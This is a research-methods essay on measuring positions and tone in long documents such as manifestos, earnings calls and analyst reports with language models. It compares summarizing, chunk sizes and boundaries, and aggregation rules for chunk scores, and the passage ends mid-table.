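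The scores varied more with which model wrote the summary than with which model scored it. The appendix allows this comparison because each model scored every summary. On economic policy, average scores from different scoring models correlated at 0.94 to 0.95, while those based on different models' summaries correlated at 0.87 to 0.91. On decentralization, the correlations were about 0.86 for different scorers and only 0.50 to 0.69 for different summaries. The pattern was the same on all six issues. A researcher with money for a few extra model calls should therefore generate more summaries before adding more scores of the same summary.

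The strongest argument for the summary stage is that people can read the summary. A researcher who knows no Hungarian can check whether an English summary of a manifesto supports a score of 6 on immigration, which they couldn't do if the model had scored the 150-page original directly. But this only helps with errors in scoring. Someone still has to read the manifesto to find out whether the summary left out an important passage.

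### Does the score need the whole document?

Benoit and colleagues call their approach holistic, meaning that the model should interpret the document as a whole, as a human reader would, instead of judging sentences in isolation and adding up the results. They illustrate the problem with two pro-worker statements. In *Das Kapital*, Marx compares capital to a vampire that lives by sucking living labor, while the British Liberal Democrats promise to set up a review of the living wage. Word counts do not easily capture how much more radical Marx is.

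But each of these statements is a single sentence, so a model that scores sentences from 0 to 100 could also tell them apart. The example shows that a method should account for meaning, but not that the model needs the rest of the document.

The other evidence has the same limitation. On economic policy, the Manifesto Project's hand-coded positions correlate with the expert surveys at less than 0.6, compared with 0.87 for the model scores. Benoit and colleagues also scored 23 coalition agreements, expecting a government's agreed policy to lie between the positions of its member parties. The model scores met this expectation in 64 percent of cases and the hand-coded ones in 38 percent. But the hand-coded positions come from counting how many sentences fall into categories such as "welfare state expansion", which ignores how strongly each sentence supports the policy. Le Mens and Gallego's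 method takes that strength into account. Benoit and colleagues therefore have good evidence against counting labels, but none against averaging sentence scores.

Their own method is also less holistic than its name suggests. The model that assigns the score receives only a few hundred words about one issue, not the whole manifesto. The summary stage mainly finds the relevant passages, and it keeps neighboring sentences together, so it could catch the broken immigration promise that sentence scoring would miss.

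The two studies' correlations, 0.98 for sentence scoring and 0.87 for summaries on economic policy, are not directly comparable because the benchmarks differ. Le Mens and Gallego's benchmark is based on the same sentences that the models scored, and it has a reliability of 0.99. Benoit and colleagues' experts rated the parties from general knowledge, without being asked to consult the manifestos. A fair test would apply all three methods to the same manifestos and compare the results with both kinds of benchmark. Neither team ran such a test, and Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated only the sentence scoring.

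Until someone does, the best basis for choosing is the construct being measured. If a party's position is the balance of what it says on a broad subject such as economic policy, averaging sentences fits the definition and works well. If the issue may take up only a few lines, the model should first find those lines, either by summarizing or by extracting them word for word. Other constructs belong to the document as a whole. The Global Populism Database, which *Populism Meets AI* (2025) describes as the most ambitious effort to measure populism so far, relies on holistic grading, in which a human coder gives one grade to a complete speech. A speech can be populist because it sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, even if few of its sentences mention both.

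### Abstracts instead of full papers

Research assessment offers another comparison between short and long inputs, because research articles come with abstracts. Several studies have asked ChatGPT to rate articles by the criteria of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the British national assessment, which awards one to four stars. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) reports that scores based on the title and abstract are about as accurate as scores based on the full text, or more accurate. The same seems to hold for impact case studies, in which universities describe the effects of their research outside academia. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's scores for these agree better with expert scores when it receives only the title and summary.

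*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) compared ChatGPT's scores from full texts and from abstracts for 58 information science articles that a university department had rated internally. Both sets of scores correlated moderately with the human ratings. Scores from the full texts tended to be higher but no closer to the human ratings. When given only the abstract, ChatGPT sometimes criticized limitations that the full paper had addressed.

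One explanation for why the abstract does as well as the full text is that it already contains the main claims and further details distract the model. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) suggests another. Full texts change which topics score well, possibly because models can't judge complicated methods and treat a long description of them as a sign of quality. If so, the abstract does as well because models make poor use of the rest of the paper. An abstract still isn't enough to judge a paper, since a mistake in the statistics will rarely appear there.

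Another weakness of abstracts is that researchers write them to impress. Kousha and Thelwall searched almost 99,000 abstracts for 282 phrases that claim novelty, such as "the first attempt". About one abstract in six contained at least one. Those abstracts had higher average ChatGPT scores in all four broad subject groups, by 0.08 to 0.11 points on the four-point scale. The difference is small, and Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge that some of those papers may have been more original. But they also cite experiments that changed only the wording. In one, Kaneko (2026) repeatedly paraphrased the abstracts of 640 manuscripts and left everything else unchanged. Three models then gave the complete papers higher ratings.

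The summary at the top therefore still influences the score when the model gets the full text. The same could happen with an annual report that opens with a letter from the chief executive. A summary that a model writes in response to a neutral question avoids some of this problem but can still repeat the document's spin.

### Do current models still overlook material in long texts?

Much of the worry about single-prompt scoring goes back to *Lost in the Middle* (2024). In that experiment, Liu and colleagues found that models used information better when it was near the beginning or end of a long prompt than when it was in the middle. A score from such a model would depend on where the relevant passage was in the document. Guides still repeat this warning. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), for example, cautions that the middle of a long prompt can become diluted.

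Newer results are mixed. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) studied one model, Hunyuan-A13B, during its training on long texts. With inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model had particular trouble retrieving a passage located between 30 and 80 percent of the way through. More training on long texts greatly reduced the problem. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no such weakness in Claude, even with 97.5 percent of the context window full. But that test used precise facts about drugs, each with a unique label and a single correct answer. A model scoring a text needs passages that are relevant to a topic, and the paper notes that these may be harder to find than precise facts.

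Scoring a manifesto's position on economic policy also takes more than finding one passage, because the model has to weigh perhaps hundreds of statements against each other. *LEAPS* (2026) shows that success at retrieval doesn't guarantee success at other tasks with long inputs. It tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, on keeping track of changing information or learning a pattern from inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Performance fell as the inputs grew, and models that performed similarly on retrieval tests differed on these tasks. None of the tasks involved scoring texts, so the results can't be converted into an expected error for a manifesto or an earnings call.

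An earnings call is short by today's standards, but a long manifesto may not be. *You don't need long context* (2026) calls a context long when it approaches a significant fraction of many leading models' context window, which it puts at about 256,000 tokens or more. By Anthropic's conversion, a 150-page manifesto in English has about 60,000 tokens, nearly a quarter of a 256,000-token window. The managers' answers in an earnings call have about a tenth as many. A model is therefore probably much less likely to overlook part of a single call than part of a long manifesto or a set of annual reports, but retrieval tests can't rule this out.

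Cutting out the middle of the document is no solution. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that a model may still use the middle, though less reliably, so removing it can destroy the answer. Researchers can test whether a model underuses the middle of their own documents by choosing documents in which a short, self-contained passage there determines the score, moving that passage to the beginning, and scoring both versions several times. If the average score changes, the model is responding to the passage's position as well as its content, and extracting the relevant passages first would be safer.

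## How much do the size and boundaries of the chunks matter?

Making the chunks longer both gives the model more text around each passage it scores and moves the boundaries, which can separate a statement from the sentence that qualifies it.

An executive might say on an earnings call, "We will double our capital spending next year. That assumes the regulator approves the merger, which now looks unlikely." Someone who read both sentences would not count on any increase. If a chunk boundary separates them, the first chunk contains a firm plan and might score 1 on Jha and colleagues' five-point scale, while the second contains only a remark about a merger and might score 0. If the call has two more chunks that don't mention investment and also score 0, its average is 0.25. Moving the boundary by one sentence, so that both sentences are in the same chunk, lowers the average to 0. That difference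 is larger than the standard deviation of Jha and colleagues' scores (0.184).

Longer chunks separate fewer statements from later sentences that qualify them. If a researcher starts a new chunk every n sentences from an arbitrary starting point, the chance that a boundary separates a statement from a qualification k sentences later is k/n, as long as k is no larger than n. Chunks of 20 sentences therefore split 5 percent of neighboring pairs and half of the pairs that are ten sentences apart.

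These errors recur in every run. Across many documents they partly cancel out, since each document is cut at a different point in its argument. But speakers often make a claim and then qualify it, so cuts may tend to make plans look firmer than they are.

### The same passage in a longer input

Longer inputs can also make a model's answers worse, even when it finds all the information it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, a small Llama model could still repeat the facts word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy was 24.2 percent lower than with short inputs. Replacing the irrelevant text with blank space also lowered accuracy, but not in every case. With 7,500 blank tokens, GPT-4o's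 accuracy on math problems fell by 7 points, while Gemini's rose by almost 8. These were 2024 models working on problems with a single right answer, so the figures are weak evidence for the size of the effect in text scoring today.

Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*. They altered one sentence in Wikipedia passages of up to 19 sentences, for example by adding a "not", and asked each model how similar the two versions were in meaning, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave scores up to 5 or 6 points lower when the altered sentence was in the first half of the passage. For the other five models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, the sentence's position changed the average score by about one point at most.

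When Aksoy and colleagues replaced the text around the altered sentence with text from an unrelated article, similarity scores rose in 19 of 21 combinations of model and type of change, by up to 9.7 points. They suggest that a false statement lowers the score less when nothing around it contradicts it. Scoring similarity is a different task from scoring an earnings call, but there too a model could give a remark more or less weight depending on what else is in its chunk.

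### Finding fewer errors in longer translations

The cleanest test of input length comes from machine translation. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to mark the errors in translations and grade their severity. The researcher then adds up the penalties to get a quality score. Human annotators had already marked the errors in these translations, which were from English into German and Spanish and from Japanese into Chinese. The models received the same material in segments of one or a few sentences (averaging 103 tokens for source and translation together), as whole documents (507 tokens), and as groups of five randomly chosen documents (2,713 tokens). The temperature was 0.

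The models marked significantly fewer errors when given a whole document than when given its segments separately, so the length of the input mattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers averaged about 300 tokens for whole documents, whereas its answers for the separate segments added up to about 1,000. Domhan and Zhu suspect that models tend to give short answers, since 99 percent of the replies in a collection of ordinary chats had fewer than 516 tokens.

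They also checked how often the models ranked two translation systems in the same order as the human annotators did. They found that this accuracy fell with longer inputs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, but report no such fall for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though its answers also became shorter. A model can miss many errors and still rank two systems correctly if it misses them evenly across both.

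Domhan and Zhu also asked the model for an overall quality score, but this did not improve the rankings of long texts. The model gave the score after listing the errors, so gaps in the list may have affected the score. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a model scores a text directly, which might avoid the problem because a number doesn't need a long answer.

The simplest of their three remedies was to include five worked examples of about the same length as the text. This barely raised the number of errors found in long inputs, and the rankings still got worse. The second, focus sentence prompting, gives the model the whole source and translation but asks about one sentence at a time. Error counts became much more stable, especially for GPT-4o, and in long documents the marked passages overlapped more with those marked by human annotators. However, this method can't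 catch a sentence that the translator left out. The third was to train GPT-4o further on 43,307 annotated examples of all three lengths. The trained model ranked systems well at every length, even though it marked fewer errors in segments and single documents than the other methods did, so a consistent count seems to matter more than a high one.

Focus sentence prompting would suit text scoring because it separates the text that the model reads from the text that it scores. The whole call is in the prompt, so the remark about the merger is always there when the model scores the spending plan. At 20 words per sentence, the managers' answers in Boustanifar and Mansouri's average call have about 200 sentences, so the method would need about 200 times as many input tokens. The input for their whole sample would cost roughly $200 with Claude Haiku 5.5 instead of a dollar, before any discount for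 sending the same text repeatedly. Domhan and Zhu tested it only on translation errors, so researchers should try it on a few documents before relying on it.

### Is there a best chunk size?

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) compared several chunk sizes in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*. They had GPT-4o judge whether the sentences of a summary agreed with the source. When they split the source, a summary sentence passed if at least one chunk supported it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing gives 50 percent.

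| Source text per prompt | Balanced accuracy, average of six datasets |
|---|---|
| Chunks of 1,024 tokens | 59.6% |
| Chunks of 2,048 tokens | 53.7% |
| Chunks of 4,096 tokens | 49.6% |
| Chunks of 8,192 tokens | 51.0% |
| Whole source | 59.4% |

The smallest chunks did slightly better than the whole source, and all the other sizes did worse than both. Wan and colleagues suggest that models still do better with shorter contexts, but if that were the reason, the whole source should have done worst.

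The paper's other results show that the 0.2-point lead means little. Three of the datasets in its main comparison had no internal divisions, so GPT-4o apparently received the same text in the "full" and "divided" conditions, but its accuracy still differed by 1.6 to 3.9 points. The poor results for larger chunks are also doubtful. The meeting transcripts in one dataset average only about 1,250 words, so nearly all of them should fit into a single chunk of 8,192 tokens. But accuracy was 50.0 percent with that chunk size and 64.3 percent with the whole transcript, so something other than the amount of text per prompt probably changed.

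Wan and colleagues also list 52.8 percent for splits at natural boundaries, such as article sections, but that row matches the figures they give elsewhere for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. GPT-4o's own results for natural boundaries on the same six datasets average 58.3 percent, only about one point below its result for the whole source.

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why no chunk size is best for every task. It divides the loss of performance into three parts: confusion that grows with the length of the input, connections between chunks that are lost in splitting, and mistakes in combining the partial results. Smaller chunks reduce the confusion but break more connections. With texts of 128,000 tokens, splitting helped with answering questions, summarizing and finding a number in a long list. It hurt when the model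 had to identify a masked character in a dialogue, because the clues were spread over the whole text.

The best chunk size also depended on the model. For one set of questions, it was 32,000 tokens for GPT-4o-mini and 16,000 for Llama 70B. Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens had mixed and mostly marginal benefits.

Xu and colleagues propose choosing the chunk size by trying each candidate size on a few random documents. They say three to five documents per size are enough to get close to the best result, but their figures only partly support this. Testing three documents per size identified a best size in one of six cases, testing five did so in four, and testing ten did so in five. The method also requires correct answers for comparison, so a researcher scoring texts would need a validation sample.

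### Tests on research texts

Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 test chunk size on the kinds of text that social scientists and finance researchers score. The most informative test is in an appendix to *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025). They used GPT-4o-mini to count the sources, topics and methods in stock analysts' reports, to estimate how a data provider's AI tool had changed them. Their normal chunks were 2,000 characters long, roughly 300 words. For 200 randomly chosen reports, they repeated the counts with chunks of 1,500 and 2,500 characters. The table shows four of their nine measures.

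| Average number per report | 1,500 characters | 2,000 characters | 2,500 characters | Correlation, 1,500 and 2,000 | Correlation, 2,000 and 2,500 | Correlation, 1,500 and 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text sources | 12.2 | 9.7 | 8.5 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Figures | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Company topics | 14.7 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Methods of historical analysis | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

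From the smallest to the largest chunks, the nine averages fell by 18 to 46 percent. Xue and colleagues write that the averages "do not differ dramatically", but the effect they estimate for the AI tool is itself only 21 to 26 percent. Their estimate can still hold, because they split all the reports in the same way and a general drop in the counts affects every report. But their counts are not comparable with those of a study that used a different chunk size.

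They attribute the drop to the model ignoring minor items in longer segments, which fits Domhan and Zhu's results. Another possibility is that smaller chunks produce more duplicates, because the same source can appear in two chunks under slightly different names.

The correlations are high for topics and text sources but low for methods of historical analysis. If chunk length caused the low correlations, scores from the two most different chunk sizes should correlate least. They do for text sources, but for historical methods they correlate most. Random error or the exact position of the boundaries is therefore a more likely cause. Xue and colleagues don't report repeated runs with the same chunks, so we can't tell which of the two it is. They also infer from the correlations that their conclusions would hold with a different chunk size, without rerunning the regressions.

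Splitting had a much larger effect in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), in which small Llama models assigned thematic labels to 21 interviews with survivors of firearm violence. The models produced as few as 98 labels from full interviews and as many as 16,000 from paired chunks. Labels from full interviews were more relevant but captured fewer of the themes that human coders had found. Neither this study nor Xue and colleagues' scored documents on a scale, so they don't show how much splitting would change a sentiment or investment score.

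*Reading Copom's Tone* (2026), which scores statements by the committee that sets Brazil's interest rate, lists sensitivity to segmentation among the checks that still need doing.

### How to test a score's sensitivity to chunking

A researcher can run such a test on a sample of, say, 200 documents that includes both short and long texts and enough documents with nonzero scores. The model, prompt, rating scale and aggregation rule stay the same.

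1. Score every document five times with the main split. The differences between these runs are random error.
2. Score the documents with chunks a quarter, half and twice as long as the main ones.
3. Return to the main size and move the starting point by a quarter, half and three quarters of a chunk. The boundaries move, while the length and number of the chunks stay almost the same.
4. Let neighboring chunks overlap. If they share m sentences, any two sentences up to m apart appear together in at least one chunk. But a chunk that ends with "We will double our capital spending" still lacks the qualification, so the overlap adds a correct reading without removing the wrong one. It is cleaner to supply the neighboring sentences as context and tell the model not to score them.
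5. Split at natural boundaries, such as the end of an analyst's question and the answers to it. These chunks differ in length, so the researcher should check whether longer ones get systematically different scores.

That makes 13 scorings of each document. For 200 calls like Boustanifar and Mansouri's, they would cost about $1.50 with Claude Haiku 5.5.

The runs from the first step are needed to interpret all the others. For a given document, the score with split j in run r is

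s_jr = μ + c_j + e_jr

where μ is the document's average score over all the splits, c_j is the effect of split j, and e_jr is random error. Two runs with the same split differ only through e, so the variance of their difference is 2σ_e². For two runs with different splits it is 2σ_c² + 2σ_e², if the effects of the splits are independent. Subtracting the first from the second isolates the effect of chunking. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 with the same split and 0.13 with different splits. The variances are 0.0025 and 0.0169, so chunking accounts for 0.0144, or 85 percent of the disagreement.

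If moving the point where the first chunk starts changes the scores, the boundaries are cutting through important passages, and averaging over several starting points will reduce the error. If only chunk size changes the scores, the cause is the length of the input or the number of chunk scores that the aggregation rule combines. In that case, averaging over starting points won't help, and the researcher needs a benchmark to choose a size.

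The researcher should compare average scores and rankings across the splits. A difference in average scores matters if the study interprets zero as "no change" or compares its scores with someone else's. Rank correlations show whether the same documents still score high or low, but they should be judged against the correlation between repeated runs of the same split. A correlation of 0.85 between two splits is no cause for concern if repeated runs also correlate at 0.85, but it is if they correlate at 0.99.

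Finally, the researcher should rescore the full collection with at least one alternative split and rerun the final regression, expressing each coefficient per standard deviation of the score. The coefficient can change even when the scores from the two splits have a high rank correlation. If longer chunks mainly lower the scores of long documents, and large firms hold longer calls, the error is related to firm size and can bias the result. To test whether two coefficients differ, the researcher can repeatedly resample firms with replacement and calculate both coefficients on each sample, since both depend on the same firms. The researcher has to choose the main split before anyone sees these coefficients, or the test becomes another way to search for a significant result.

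## Should chunk scores be averaged, or should the most extreme chunk decide?

Once every chunk has a score, the researcher needs a formula to combine them. Suppose a document has K chunks with scores s₁, s₂, …, s_K between −1 and 1, and R of those chunks say something about the construct. These are the main options:

| Rule | Document score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (s₁ + … + s_K) / K, with irrelevant chunks counted as 0 | Tone of the whole text, including how much of it deals with the subject |
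| Mean over relevant chunks | Sum of the relevant scores / R | Tone of the passages that deal with the subject |
| Length-weighted mean | (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K), where w_i is the number of words in chunk i | Tone of the whole text, word for word |
| Maximum | The highest s_i | The strongest positive statement |
| Extreme-chunk rule | The s_i furthest from zero, with its sign | The strongest statement in either direction |
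| Top-k mean | Mean of the k scores furthest from zero | The few strongest statements |

A mean suits a construct that belongs to the text as a whole, such as the sentiment of an earnings call. The maximum is suited to detecting whether a text contains something at all, such as an admission of a data breach anywhere in a company's annual report. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on grading the steps of a model's reasoning, states the assumption behind using the maximum, which is that a set counts as positive if at least one member is positive. The extreme-chunk rule extends this to constructs with two directions, such as expansion and cuts.

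Weighting the mean by chunk length matters when chunks differ in length. If a call has three chunks of 2,500 words that each score 0.4 and a last chunk of 500 words of thanks and goodbyes that scores 0, the plain mean is 0.30 and the length-weighted mean is 0.375. The drawback is that length weighting makes a blunt one-line answer count for less than a rambling one.

The five short texts below have chunks of equal length, so the length-weighted mean equals the plain mean. Zeros stand for chunks that don't mention the subject.

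| Chunk scores | Plain mean | Relevant mean | Maximum | Extreme chunk | Top-2 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The extreme-chunk rule gives the first two texts the same score, although the first is positive only once and the second is positive throughout. The third text contains the strongest possible positive statement, but two thirds of it leans negative. Its mean of 0 doesn't show how strong that statement is, while taking the extreme, 1, ignores the negative chunks. The fourth text has the same scores with the signs reversed, so taking the maximum misses its strongest statement, which is negative.

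### When silence counts as zero

The last row is the first text again, cut into six chunks instead of three, with the one relevant passage still in a single chunk. The plain mean has halved and every other score has stayed the same. Irrelevant chunks add nothing to the sum but still count in K, so

plain mean = (R / K) × mean over relevant chunks

The first factor, the share of chunks that mention the subject, depends on how the researcher cut the text. Finer cutting doesn't always lower this share. If the relevant chunk had discussed investment throughout, both its halves would have been relevant, and the share would have stayed at one third.

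Chunk length affects the plain mean most when a subject comes up briefly but often. Suppose a call of 200 sentences mentions investment in every twentieth sentence, and the model gives 0.5 to any chunk that mentions it and 0 to the rest. With one-sentence chunks, the plain mean is 10/200 × 0.5 = 0.025. With 20-sentence chunks, all ten chunks contain a mention and the mean is 0.5, twenty times as high. The mean over relevant chunks is 0.5 in both cases.

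Political scientists faced this problem long before language models. The Manifesto Project's left-right index is the percentage of right-wing sentences minus the percentage of left-wing ones. *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts* (Lowe, Benoit and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manifesto with 200 sentences, of which 100 are right-wing and none are left-wing. It scores 50. If the party adds 50 sentences that are neither, the score drops to 40, as if the party had moved to the left.

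Dividing by the number of left-wing and right-wing sentences alone solves this, but then any manifesto without left-wing sentences gets the highest possible score, whether it has one right-wing sentence or a hundred. Lowe and colleagues therefore propose a logarithmic scale:

position = log((right + 0.5) / (left + 0.5))

The score on this scale depends on the ratio of the two counts. Adding one sentence against European integration to a text with 50 for and 20 against moves the score by only 0.05, but adding one to a text with 10 for and 4 against moves it by 0.20. For one-sided texts, the score also depends on length. A text with one right-wing sentence and no left-wing ones scores 1.1, but with a hundred right-wing sentences instead, it scores 5.3. Researchers who use graded chunk scores need this scale less, because a text with only mildly right-wing chunks averages, say, 0.3 and doesn't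 jump to the end of the scale.

The mean over relevant chunks, which Le Mens and Gallego used for their sentence scores, has its own weaknesses. If only one chunk is relevant, the document score is as noisy as that chunk's score. If none is, the formula divides zero by zero, and the researcher has to drop the document or fill in a value. Dropping it is reasonable for a party that never mentions immigration, since silence doesn't make a party centrist. But a company that says nothing about planned investment may well be planning no change, and dropping such companies leaves a sample of those with something to announce. The researcher can instead enter the share of relevant chunks and their mean score in the regression as separate variables, to test whether attention to the subject or the direction of the statements predicts the outcome.

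#### Neutral is different from irrelevant

A chunk can also discuss the subject and come out balanced, which deserves a real zero. *Reading Copom's Tone*, the index of Brazilian central bank statements, keeps the two cases apart. The model labels each sentence as hawkish (favoring tighter policy), dovish (favoring looser policy), neutral or out of context, and the score is

(w_H × N_H − w_D × N_D) / (N_H + N_D + N_N)

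where the N's count hawkish, dovish and neutral sentences, and w_H and w_D are the average strength, from 0 to 1, of the hawkish and dovish phrases in the statement. The 98 out-of-context sentences, of 1,498 in total, don't count at all.

Neutral sentences make up 42 percent of the total and strongly affect the score. The most hawkish statement in the sample, from August 2021, has 14 hawkish sentences, no dovish ones and 4 neutral ones, and scores 0.570. The January 2025 statement has 11 hawkish sentences, no dovish ones and 6 neutral ones, and scores 0.479. The formula implies that the hawkish phrases had an average strength of 0.73 in the first statement and 0.74 in the second. The neutral sentences therefore account for the whole gap, and without them January 2025 would rank slightly higher.

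Counting balanced sentences makes sense for an index of overall tone. But the prompt also tells the model to label sentences that only report the rate decision as "neutral", so that the index doesn't simply repeat the decision. Those sentences still count in the denominator and pull the score towards zero. Labeling them "out of context" would have served the purpose better.

### How errors enter the document score

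Suppose a text contains nothing about the construct, so each of its K chunks should score 0, but each score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. If the document score is the plain mean of the chunk scores, the errors partly cancel and its standard deviation is σ/√K.

The maximum picks out the largest error instead. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single error stays below one standard deviation with a probability of 84 percent. All the errors in a document do so with a probability of 0.84 to the power K, which is about 60 percent for 3 chunks, 18 percent for 10 and less than 1 percent for 30. The expected maximum therefore rises with the number of chunks. The extreme-chunk rule picks the error furthest from zero in either direction, so positive and negative errors balance out across documents, but their typical size still grows. In units of σ:

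| Chunks | Plain mean: average distance from zero | Maximum: average score | Extreme chunk: average score | Extreme chunk: average distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.54 | 0 | 1.88 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 2.04 | 0 | 2.32 |

If σ is 0.1, the highest chunk score averages 0.085 in a text of 3 chunks and 0.204 in a text of 30, although neither text contains anything about the subject.

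These figures are for the worst case, in which no chunk stands out. If one chunk deserves 0.8 and the others 0, errors of 0.1 will almost never change which chunk is highest, and the bias nearly disappears. Real errors also follow a different pattern, since a model usually gives an irrelevant chunk exactly 0 and only occasionally misreads it. Even so, if the model wrongly finds a strong statement in 2 percent of irrelevant chunks, the chance of at least one such error is 6 percent with 3 chunks, 18 percent with 10 and 45 percent with 30.

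Repeated runs reduce this bias only if the researcher averages each chunk's scores before taking the maximum. Suppose the model scores ten chunks four times, with independent errors of 0.1 in each run. Averaging each chunk's four scores first halves the errors and lowers the expected maximum from 0.154 to 0.077. Taking the maximum in each run and then averaging the four document scores leaves it at 0.154, because the maximum picks up the largest error in every run, which turns random error into systematic error.

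#### Ties and jumps

The extreme-chunk rule is also unstable when a document contains strong statements in both directions. Chunks of 0.5 and −0.5 are equally far from zero, and Jha and colleagues gave such calls a score of 0. Chunks of 0.5 and −0.4 would give a document score of 0.5, and chunks of 0.4 and −0.5 would give −0.5. A change of 0.1 in one chunk can therefore move the document score by a quarter of the scale or not at all, depending on the other chunks.

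Ties are common on a five-point scale. If chunks are independent, Jha and colleagues' published chunk shares imply a tie in about one in ten calls split into four chunks. A document score of 0 can mean that managers announced nothing, or that they announced an expansion in one division and cuts in another. A finer scale makes exact ties rarer, but when the strongest positive and negative chunks are close, a small change in either can still flip the sign of the document score. The researcher can avoid both problems by recording the highest and lowest chunk scores as two variables. The third text in the example would get 1 and −0.5, which describes it better than either 0 or 1.

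### Rules in between

Hospital researchers worked on the same trade-off in 2019. Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019), in *ClinicalBERT*, trained a small language model on the notes of intensive care patients to predict whether a patient would be back in hospital within 30 days. The model could process only 512 tokens at a time, so they split each patient's notes into n pieces, had the model give a probability for each piece, and combined the results as

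P = (P_max + P_mean × n/c) / (1 + n/c)

with c set to 2 after tests on held-out patients. They included the maximum because many pieces have no bearing on readmission and would drown out those that do. They included the mean because a single misjudged piece could otherwise decide the result, and they let its weight grow with n because a longer record is more likely to contain such a piece. With c = 2, the mean gets 60 percent of the weight for 3 pieces, 83 percent for 10 and 94 percent for 30.

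Huang and colleagues report that this formula predicted readmission 3 to 8 percent better than the mean alone, but give no figure for the maximum alone. If one piece gets a probability of 0.8 and all the others 0, the patient's score is 0.48 with 3 pieces, 0.20 with 10 and 0.075 with 30. In a long record, the formula therefore discounts a single high-scoring piece, whether it was misjudged or is the only note that records a real danger.

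Xu, Hogan and colleagues (2020) later had much less success with the formula when they applied it to the notes of kidney transplant patients in *Noise Pollution in Hospital Readmission Prediction*. On a measure where guessing gives 50 and perfect prediction 100, it reached 52 to 53 for four types of notes, while a simple model based on word counts reached 59 to 62. This is weak evidence against the formula, because there were only about 2,000 patients and the training treated every piece of a readmitted patient's notes as an example of readmission, including pieces unrelated to it.

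The top-k mean, which averages the k highest chunk scores, is another compromise, and search engines have used versions of it. *Utilizing BERT for Information Retrieval* (2024) describes systems that rank a document by its k best sentences together with a conventional search score. The top-k mean does not remove the length bias, even though no single error decides the result. If the researcher averages the three highest scores and the chunk scores are only noise, the expected result is 0 for 3 chunks (where the top-3 mean is the plain mean), 1.07σ for 10 and 1.67σ for 30. It rises by more between 3 and 30 chunks than the maximum does.

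Taking a fixed share of the chunks works better. The mean of the top tenth is 1.54σ for 10 chunks and 1.67σ for 30, and levels off at about 1.75σ. But a single real statement then counts for less as the text grows. If one of 30 chunks scores 0.5 and the rest score 0, the top tenth averages 0.17. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because any rule that allows one genuine statement to decide the score of a text, however long, also allows one misreading to decide it.

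Work on detecting sounds in recordings suggests a smoother rule. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) includes a weighted mean in which each score serves as its own weight. For scores from −1 to 1, the weights can be the distances from zero:

document score = (|s₁|s₁ + … + |s_K|s_K) / (|s₁| + … + |s_K|)

Chunks that score zero don't affect the result, so cutting the first text into six chunks leaves its score at 0.5. The third text gets 0.25. Chunks of 0.5 and −0.5 give 0, and changing the second to −0.4 moves the score only to 0.1. In long texts that contain only noise, the errors shrink as the number of chunks grows, as they do with a plain mean, but they are about twice as large. Researchers should compare this method with a benchmark before relying on it, since a method that works well on sound recordings may not work well on earnings calls.

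### Published comparisons

It is unclear which aggregation rule Jha and colleagues tested. Most other comparisons of aggregation rules come from document search, where a system scores passages first and then ranks documents by how well they answer a query. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) lists three early ways to score a document: by its best passage score, its first passage score or the sum of all its passage scores.

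In document search, scoring a document by its best passage has often worked better than combining the scores of several passages. *Adapting Learned Sparse Retrieval for Long Documents* (2023) found that most existing aggregation rules did worse as the system used more segments of each document, except for taking the maximum score. *On the Reproducibility of Learned Sparse Retrieval Adaptations for Long Documents* (2025) repeated the experiments and again found that the maximum consistently did better than other rules. But *PARADE* (2020) cites experiments in which combining passage scores predicted a document's relevance better than the maximum did, and notes that more relevant documents also contain a larger number of relevant passages. These results are compatible if people wanted different things from their searches. Someone looking up a fact needs only one good passage, but someone who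 wants to learn about a subject needs a document that covers it at length.

*Lost in a Single Vector* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared averaging with taking the maximum, on both planted facts and more natural material. The system turns each chunk into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then merges the lists into one per document.

| Test | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
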